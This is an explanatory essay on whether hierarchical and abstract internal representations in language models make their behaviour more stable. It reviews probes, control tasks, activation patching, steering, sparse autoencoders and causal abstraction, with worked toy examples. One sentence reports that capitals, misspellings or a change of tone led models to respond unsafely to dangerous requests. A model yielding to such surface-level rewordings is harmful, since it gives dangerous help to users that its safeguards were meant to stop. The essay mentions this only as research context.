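# Hierarchical and abstract representations in neural language models, and whether they make behaviour more stable

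## What the question means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Nobody programs grammar, concepts or maps into it, but researchers who examine the numbers inside trained models have found patterns that look like grammar trees, families of concepts, variables, maps and character traits. One question is how these patterns arise, and a more practical one is whether they make a model's behaviour more stable. A stable model gives the same answer when the wording changes, handles inputs unlike its training text, keeps track of the situation and stays coherent over many pages.

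The question involves three claims that are easy to confuse: an analyst can read a structure out of a model's activity, the model uses that structure in its computation, and using it makes the model's behaviour more stable. The first is the easiest to establish, but it doesn't imply the other two.

### How a transformer predicts a word

Take the unfinished sentence "The cats near the dog". A competent writer of English might continue it with "sleep" but not with "sleeps".

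Language models usually use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model looks up each token in a large table, where the token's row is a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives typical sizes of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 768 numbers for each vector. In the design it describes, a second vector marks each token's position, so the input also records that "cats" came second and "dog" fifth.

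The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one token position, the first addition comes from attention and the second from a feed-forward network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

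Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. This allows the vector at "dog" to include the information that an earlier noun was plural. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this network as a memory. In this interpretation, the network compares the current vector with many stored patterns and, for each one that matches, adds a stored vector in proportion to the strength of the match.

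After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model gets the verb agreement right, "sleep" has a higher probability than "sleeps". A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

### One objective, more than one mechanism

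Training sets the numbers in all those tables and matrices. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three words,

$$P(\text{The cats sleep}) = P(\text{The}) \times P(\text{cats} \mid \text{The}) \times P(\text{sleep} \mid \text{The cats}).$$

Training adjusts the network to make such products as large as possible over the texts in the corpus. At each position, all that counts is how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is next-token prediction, and it names an objective. It leaves open how the network arrives at its probabilities. (Developers of current models add further training for following instructions and for reasoning step by step in text. The gap between objective and mechanism remains there too.)

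Either of two mechanisms could make the verb agree with "cats". One matches the verb to the nearest noun, relying on a surface statistic, which is a regularity in what tokens occur near each other. The other works out which noun is the subject and matches the verb to that.

| Text so far | Nearest-noun rule | Subject rule |
|---|---|---|
| The cats | sleep | sleep |
| The cats near the dogs | sleep | sleep |
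| The dog near the cat | sleeps | sleeps |
| The cats near the dog | sleeps | sleep |

On a corpus made only of sentences like the first three, both mechanisms would get the same training score, and no test on such sentences could tell them apart. They behave differently on the fourth sentence. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Suppose a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and is asked for another valid string. One learner might answer "3,4 -> 5" because it took the example to be about the number line, while another might answer "3,4 -> 3" because it stayed close to the characters it saw. The example is consistent with both interpretations. Which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that favours some solutions over others.

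Real corpora are messier than the table. They contain many sentences of the fourth kind, so learning to predict well can itself lead a network towards the subject rule. But they also contain trillions of tokens, so it is hard to be sure that a test sentence is unfamiliar to the model. A model may also learn both mechanisms and combine them.

### Hierarchical, abstract, symbol-like

"Hierarchical" has four senses in this literature, and a finding about one provides little evidence about the others. The oldest is the grammar tree, in which phrases sit inside larger phrases, as "near the dog" sits inside the subject "the cats near the dog". The second is categories within categories, such as cats within mammals and mammals within animals. The third is the network's depth, with early layers handling something like spelling and later ones something like meaning. The fourth is the timescale of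 change. One part of a model's internal state might change with every word while another changes only when the topic does. The layer equation above allows abstraction to grow with depth, because each layer can use the results of earlier ones, but does not require it.

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. It is abstract with respect to a property if it stays the same when surface details change but the property does not. For example, a pattern that appears after "The cats near the dog" and "The keys on the table", but not after "The cat near the dogs", is a candidate for an abstract representation of "plural subject". The model also needs to represent the difference between cats and keys.

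A "symbol-like" representation must also record which word fills which role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a network encoded a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be encoded identically. A role such as "subject" is a variable, the word in it is a filler, and linking the two is binding. A network could in principle keep a separate, unanalysed vector for each combination of word and role, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object", but McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely in a large model because it would have to learn an enormous number of them.

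The last ingredient is a rule that applies to any filler. For example, the rule that "P" follows from "P and Q" holds for any P and Q, including long expressions that nobody has written down before.

### The dispute over symbols

That example of a rule comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They accepted that networks represent things, but objected that a network's representation of a complex expression does not contain representations of its parts. In a conventional symbol-processing machine, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A". In a network with one node for "A&B" and another for "A", the first node can switch on the second but does not contain it. The modeller chooses the nodes' labels,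 and changing them would not change how the network runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this matters because thought is systematic. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist can memorise one line of a phrase book without the rest. We would expect the two abilities to go together if the sentences consist of the same parts in the same kind of arrangement, but not if each is an unanalysed whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, as silicon does, but said the explanation would then lie in the symbols. They also held that a machine counts as symbolic only if the structure of its symbols causes its behaviour. Similarly, reading a structure out of a language model does not show that the model uses it.

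The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2001. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) lists the three things he thought any adequate account of the mind must include: operations over variables, recursively structured representations (structures that can contain structures of the same kind), and a distinction between individuals and kinds, such as between this cat and cats in general. He objected that the neural networks then popular could not extend a universal rule to items outside the range of their training examples, whereas a speaker can add "-ing" to a verb they have just heard for the first time. Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* also described several ways neural systems could be organised to manipulate symbols, so he was not objecting to neural networks as such.

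Paul Smolensky's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn was that they had overlooked what a pattern spread over many units can do. His construction, the tensor product representation, gives each filler a vector and each role a vector, multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other to make a grid, and adds up the grids. With toy numbers, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave the verb out. Then

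$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas simply adding the two word vectors gives (4, 3) both times. Multiplying the first grid by the subject vector returns (1, 2), which is "cats". The role vectors need not be as tidy as these. As Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, explained, a simple operation recovers each filler exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When a structure has too many roles for the available units, the bindings begin to blur into one another. There is no hard limit at which the scheme suddenly stops working.

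Fodor's side rejected this, answering that the vector for a whole sentence does not contain its parts in a way that lets them cause anything. The disagreement was therefore about whether the structure that can be recovered from a vector also affects what the network does. Experiments on large language models can now address that question. McCoy and colleagues argue from their experiments that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. Griffiths and colleagues also expect an answer between full implementation of symbols and no symbols at all, though they find symbols most useful for describing the problem that a mind or a network has to solve.

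A more recent criticism is specific to language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's later post on the phrase, describes systems that closely model which bits of words tend to occur together. This criticism contains two claims. The first is that the model runs on surface statistics, and evidence from inside a model can count against it. The second is that text alone gives a model no contact with what words are about, and even a perfect grammar tree in the residual stream would not count against that.

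### Four measures of stability

Systematicity, the property Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about, is one kind of stability, but a user of a language model would want more. "Stable" here covers four properties that need separate tests.

The simplest kind of stability is invariance to surface changes. One way to measure it is to ask a model the same question in twenty wordings, some with typing errors or odd capitals, and count how often the answer changes. Griffiths and colleagues judge that today's models are not extremely sensitive to wording, but they also cite work in which capitals, misspellings or a change of tone led models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests. A fair test must also include changes that should alter the answer, because a model that ignored word order would seem stable when it answered "Do cats chase dogs?" and "Do dogs chase cats?" in the same way.

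Testing whether a network generalises to unfamiliar inputs requires a deliberate gap in its training data. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen created such a gap. They trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning, using data in which certain words appeared in only one position. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject, the networks often made errors on sentences where it was the object.

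This result challenges the expectation that good structure brings good behaviour, because McCoy and colleagues find role-and-filler structure in every kind of network they examined. They use word2vec, an early program that learned one vector per word, to suggest how both findings could be true. Its vectors reportedly satisfied equations such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Later work has questioned these equations, but the example assumes they hold. Word2vec is a lookup table, so if the training text had never contained "queen", nothing would have moved that word's vector into its proper place. The structure would exist only for words in the training text. Whether transformers fail in this way is an open question.

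State consistency means treating two different histories alike when they lead to the same situation. This is easy to test in chess, where White can move the king's pawn and then the king's knight, or the knight and then the pawn. If Black also reverses the order of its replies, the final position is the same. A model that tracks the board should then give each legal move the same probability after either sequence, but a model that continues familiar strings of moves may not.

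Stable behaviour can also mean staying coherent over long outputs, which includes recovering from errors. A researcher could test this by having a model keep an account book through five hundred transactions and noting where the balance first goes wrong. The researcher could then plant a false balance at entry one hundred and see whether the model corrects it or builds on it in later entries.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The nearest-noun rule is invariant, in that replacing "cats" with "keys" or "near" with "beside" doesn't change the verb it chooses, but it fails when the two nouns in a sentence differ in number. A model might also track a chess position perfectly for thirty moves and still lose track of the argument in a long report.

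Stable behaviour can still be wrong or harmful. A model that gives the same wrong date for a battle under fifty phrasings gets a perfect score for invariance, and so does one that explains how to make a poison however politely or clumsily the user asks.

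## How structure inside a model is detected

The four tests of stability measure only what a model writes. To find out whether a structure such as "plural subject" exists inside the model, researchers have to examine the vectors in its residual stream. They can simply read those vectors, or they can change them and check whether the output changes too, which supports the stronger claim that the structure affects what the model writes.

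### Probes and difference-of-means directions

Suppose a researcher runs many sentences through a model, stores the residual-stream vector at the last token of each one, and labels each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. A probe is a small classifier that the researcher trains to recover the labels from the vectors, while the language model itself stays fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

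$$y \sim \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the model's vector and $y$ is the label. Training sets only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. With two labels, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of vectors and checks which side $h$ is on. (A variant for grammar, the structural probe, reads distances in a grammar tree instead of labels.)

A simpler method uses only averages. Let $\mu_{\text{pl}}$ be the mean of the plural vectors and $\mu_{\text{sg}}$ the mean of the singular ones. The difference-of-means direction, and the score it gives to a new vector, are

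$$d = \mu_{\text{pl}} - \mu_{\text{sg}}, \qquad s(h) = d \cdot \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{pl}} + \mu_{\text{sg}})\right)$$

and a positive score means "plural". To see this in two dimensions, let the plural mean be (5, 3) and the singular mean (1, 1). The direction is then (4, 2), and the halfway point is (3, 2). A new vector (4, 3) differs from the halfway point by (1, 1), so its score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6, and it counts as plural.

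A researcher can also use the same direction to edit the vector. Subtracting (4, 2) from the new vector gives (0, 1), which has a score of −14 and so counts as singular. The edited vector is one unit to the left of the singular mean, as the original was one unit to the left of the plural mean. This arithmetic only changes stored numbers, so to learn whether the model uses the direction, the researcher has to put the edited vector back into the run and check whether "sleeps" becomes more likely than "sleep".

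Both methods assume that a property corresponds to a direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes this as a recurring observation in deep networks, which researchers have formalised as the linear representation hypothesis. But a direction found in one kind of input may not carry over to another. The paper measures how well a concept's directions align across kinds of input, and relates this alignment to the errors a probe makes when it is trained on one kind and tested on another. In realistic networks, the alignment can rise and fall during training and seldom becomes perfect. A probe for an abstract "plural subject" should therefore be tested on nouns and constructions absent from its training set.

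### What control tasks test

A probe can succeed without revealing much about the model. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that if the vectors preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, even if the model has done little more than preserve the words.

A control task helps show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. One study used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 labels such as "singular noun". For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because these labels don't follow grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

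| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real labels, but it could also memorise most of the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A probe with one hidden layer was also tested on finding the word that each word depends on, and it did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real and random versions of a task, can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on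 the second, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This assumes that a representation cannot contain anything that helps with random labels, an assumption questioned in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). That paper's probe reached 74.48% on a random tagging task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair against methods that treat selectivity as conclusive, since the vectors do carry word identity and the random task depends on it.

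A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

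### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests for structure without a classifier. The researcher measures the distance between the model's vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those a hypothesis predicts.

In a small example, two plural sentences have the vectors (5, 3) and (4, 3), and two singular ones have (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the model represents only grammatical number, pairs that share a number should be close and the other pairs far apart, so the predicted distance is 0 for the two matching pairs and 1 for the other four. The actual distances are 1 for the matching pairs and between 3.6 and 5.4 for the rest, so the correlation between predicted and actual distances is about 0.95.

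Because the method compares distances instead of individual coordinates, it can compare two models with vectors of different lengths, or a model with recordings from a brain. But its results can easily mislead. If the plural sentences were all longer than the singular ones, a model that represented only length could produce the same correlation. Like a probe, the method shows at most that the information is present.

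### Patching, steering and unnatural states

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information by copying activations from one run into another. A researcher runs "The cats near the dog" and "The cat near the dog", saves the vector at "cats" in some layer of the first run, and substitutes it for the vector at "cat" in the second. If "sleep" becomes more probable than "sleeps", something in that vector affects the verb form. The effect may come from more than grammatical number, because the patch copies everything that distinguishes the two vectors. Researchers can narrow the patch to one attention head, one neuron or one direction.

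A successful patch shows that the information is enough to change the verb in that sentence. The model may not need this copy of the information, however, because another component may also carry it. Researchers test whether the model needs the information by removing it and checking whether the model performs worse, though the rest of the network can sometimes compensate.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the model's vector, with a strength $\alpha$:

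$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If adding the difference-of-means direction makes plural verbs more likely across many sentences, the researcher can use it to control verb number. Without the intervention, the model may still produce singular and plural verbs through a different mechanism, especially if the added vector is much larger than any the model produces itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

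Even a modest patch can push a model into a state it never normally enters. Suppose every plural vector in the toy example lies within one unit of the mean, (5, 3). The vectors (6, 3) and (5, 4) both qualify. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (6, 4), which is √2 (about 1.41) units from the mean and therefore outside the range of natural plural vectors. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs will produce such vectors for almost any shape of cloud of natural vectors. They also found that three widely used methods, including difference-of-means patching, produced vectors that diverged from natural ones.

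Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a stray part $v$ to a vector $h$ has no effect when $Wv = 0$, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. An edit is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. The model may then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, or change its behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps edited vectors close to natural ones. In a model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate, though they present it only as a first step.

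### Sparse autoencoders and broad features

Probes, and patches aimed at a particular property, require the researcher to guess in advance what the model represents. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. They address a problem that researchers call superposition: a model may store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap and can interfere. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

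$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the model's vector, $f(x)$ is a long list made up mostly of zeros, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry in the list is a latent. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active latents small. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents, with about 40 active per token in one version. Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent and try to name what it responds to.

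Training a dictionary to use few latents at a time makes hierarchy harder to recover. Suppose the model represents the name "Lily" as $p + c$, where $p$ is a direction for female names and $c$ is a direction for this name in particular. A dictionary containing $p$ and $c$ needs two active latents to reconstruct "Lily". A dictionary containing $p$ and the combined direction $p + c$ needs only one, so training favours it. The latent for $p$ must then stay off for "Lily", so it represents female names except Lily. This is called feature absorption, and Bussmann and colleagues observed it in a small model trained on children's stories. In feature splitting, the broad latent disappears altogether, as when separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single "punctuation mark" latent. Larger dictionaries make both problems worse. A researcher who looked for a "punctuation" latent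 and found none might wrongly conclude that the model had no such category.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, try to recover several levels at once. Their training loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the last term is a standard auxiliary loss. In the Gemma experiment, $m$ took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents therefore have to reconstruct the vector without help from the others. If the latent for female names were among them but did not fire on "Lily", and the latent for "Lily" came later, their reconstruction would miss the female part of the vector and the loss would rise. Broad latents therefore tend to come early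 and to fire on all the cases they cover.

Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption by treating a word's first letter as the broad feature and recording when its latents failed because latents for particular words had taken their place. With 40 active latents per token, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar autoencoder without nesting. The nested version explained 70% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 72% for the other, and took about 50% longer to train.

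Bussmann and colleagues also reported that nesting separated concepts more cleanly, based partly on two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the benchmark suite that contains both and concluded that researchers should not use either to evaluate autoencoders. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Perturbation scores also varied with the random seed, with a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021 across five runs on the same autoencoder with 50 latents removed. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished four similar Matryoshka variants better than chance. The most reliable test was a probe restricted to a few latents and run on 113 datasets.

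The audit did not cover the absorption measure, so it gives no reason to doubt the fall from 0.49 to 0.05, but the claim about cleaner concepts has lost part of its support. With nested latents, the loss itself pushes broad features towards the front of the dictionary, so finding them there does not show that the model works in levels. Researchers still have to intervene on a latent to learn whether the model uses it.

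### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a whole proposed algorithm by comparing the effects of interventions on the algorithm with those of corresponding interventions on the network. Geiger (2025) uses it as a common framework for describing patching, steering and sparse autoencoders.

A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes $L$, whether the first two objects match, then $R$, whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if $L = R$. Given A, A, B, C, the algorithm sets $L$ to true and $R$ to false, so it answers "no". Given D, E, F, F, it sets $L$ to false. Copying that value of $L$ into the run on A, A, B, C makes both variables false, so the answer becomes "yes".

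The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network, copying only the part of the vector that supposedly holds $L$, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A variable rarely has neurons to itself. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a map $\phi$ that expresses the network's vector in new coordinates and reserves some of them for $L$. The edited vector is

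$$\hat{h} = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

where $D$ selects the reserved coordinates. The network stays fixed while training adjusts $\phi$ to make the swaps succeed. In the usual version $\phi$ is a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts that researchers could not match the equality algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but that a rotation was enough to reveal it. Matching interventions do not settle everything. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two systems can agree under corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is represented.

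### The nonlinear-map objection

The result of such a test depends heavily on how flexible the map $\phi$ is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with an unrestricted map, almost any network perfectly matches any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, is large enough to fit the algorithm, gives every input its own internal state at each layer, and has at least one state at each layer that leads to each possible answer. Roughly, every state then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that sends each swap to a state with the required answer. The match then comes from the map's computation rather than the network's.

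Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the network stores the information linearly, which may be false, and this is the dilemma in the paper's title.

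The same paper provides part of the answer, because the map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* bases its reply on this kind of generalisation. It accepts the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that such a match explains little unless it predicts what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child passes the equality task with shapes and faces because she has learned the general algorithm, she should also pass with arrows, and if she fails, the explanation was wrong. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price question that switches to Turkish lira.

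I find this reply persuasive as a standard for explanation, but a match found with a linear map can still fail to meet it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can pass the causal test by combining two directions that are unrelated in the model. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector records the subject's gender and the second determines the verb's number, with a plural verb whenever it is positive. "The man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5), so both take a singular verb. Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of "the woman" gives (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural. The experiment seems to show that gender controls verb number, although the model never uses gender to determine it.

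An algorithm for two-digit addition might have a variable for carrying the one. If a researcher runs 27 + 64 and swaps in the value of that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the model barely needed the two dimensions that the map relied on, since deleting them lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

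Makelov and colleagues had already warned of a related problem in 2023. They described an "interpretability illusion", in which a patch links a direction that has no effect on the output to one that is normally dormant. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. The parasite cases are harder to dismiss because they can involve directions that the model uses for something else.

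### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about an internal structure can support four claims of increasing strength. The table shows what each would require for "plural subject".

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Readable | A selective probe finds the subject's number in sentences unlike those it trained on. |
| Used by the model | Swapping number between ordinary runs changes the verb as predicted, and removing it damages agreement. |
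| Used reliably | The swaps also work with new nouns, constructions and prompts, and wrong verbs go with wrong internal values. |
| Beneficial to behaviour | Models with the structure do better on a test of stability than otherwise similar models without it. |

The condition about wrong verbs comes from the philosophy of representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts the requirement that anything that represents a property must be able to misrepresent it. If the model writes "The cats near the dog sleeps" and its internal value for the subject's number is "singular", that value helps explain the mistake. If the value is "plural", the model had the right information but failed to use it.

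Showing that structure makes a model's behaviour more stable requires comparing models. If deleting the direction that encodes grammatical number ruins a model's grammar, that model depends on the direction, but a model that had learned agreement another way might be just as stable. Researchers can get better evidence by training two networks that differ only in whether something encourages the structure to form, then testing both on the same unfamiliar sentences.

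## Grammar trees, concept categories and layers

A grammar tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The cats near the dog sleep", "cats" depends on "sleep" as its subject, "near" depends on "cats", "dog" depends on "near", and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Cats" is one link from "sleep" and "dog" is three, even though "dog" is next to "sleep" in the text. A model that matched each verb to the closest noun in the tree would therefore get this sentence right, but the nearest-noun rule would not.

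### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's vectors contain these distances. Their structural probe learns a single matrix $B$ for all sentences, multiplies each word's vector by it, and measures the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

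Training adjusts only $B$, to bring the squared distances as close as possible to the distances in trees that human annotators drew:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T^\ell}(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $\ell$ numbers the training sentences, $|s^\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$, and $d_{T^\ell}$ is the distance in its tree. The matrix lets the probe discard whatever else the vectors encode.

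Suppose $B$ sends "sleep" to (0, 0, 0), "cats" to (1, 0, 0), "near" to (1, 1, 0) and "dog" to (1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "cats" to "sleep" is 1, and from "dog" to "sleep" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the tree. The other four pairs match too. The squared distances match the tree because each link is a step in a new perpendicular direction, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of perpendicular steps add up. To recover the tree, a program joins all the words using the smallest possible total distance, which here gives the chain sleep–cats–near–dog. A second version of the probe estimates a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector. The squared lengths here are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

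Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo and BERT, using newspaper sentences. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words based on the text on both sides.

| Source of the trees | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distances | Root word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
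| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

English words often depend on a neighbour, so linking each word to the next recovers almost half the links. The untrained layer is the fairer baseline, and BERT beat it by about 22 percentage points. Giving $B$ more than 64 or 128 output dimensions did not improve the probe further, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions.

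*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explainer that accompanies the paper, suggests why this kind of structure might help a model predict text. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food. In the grammar tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away. A model that gets this right can predict a next sentence in which the chef stocks up and returns to the restaurant.

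### Grammar or familiar words?

A probe might recover many links without using grammar. If it has learned that dogs tend to bark, it can link "dog" to "barks" wherever the two words appear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense sentences, which they called Jabberwocky after Lewis Carroll's poem. They replaced many of the words in real sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type. For example, "The cats near the dog sleep" might become "The blivs near the trone gleep", which has the same tree.

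Probes trained on ordinary sentences did worse on these sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the structural probe's results for each model with a baseline that predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length, regardless of its words. BERT's lead over this baseline, measured by correlation with the true distances between words in the tree, fell from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a baseline that links each word to the next. Scores on a different probe, which is trained to predict the links between words, fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, though BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline without context.

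Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than of the models, because the probes were not trained on nonsense. The invented words were also unfamiliar to the language models. Their other objection, which applies even to a perfect score, is that these probes ignore the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence therefore has only 125 possible trees, compared with just over a billion when links have directions and labels, so a probe can do well much more easily by guessing common shapes.

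More recent tests support a weaker form of the original finding. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes tend to link words close together in the text. They also represent deeply nested structures poorly, and extra nouns or ungrammatical verb forms interfere with them. But they recover links far more accurately than a word-order baseline, and the predictability of individual words does not seem to affect them.

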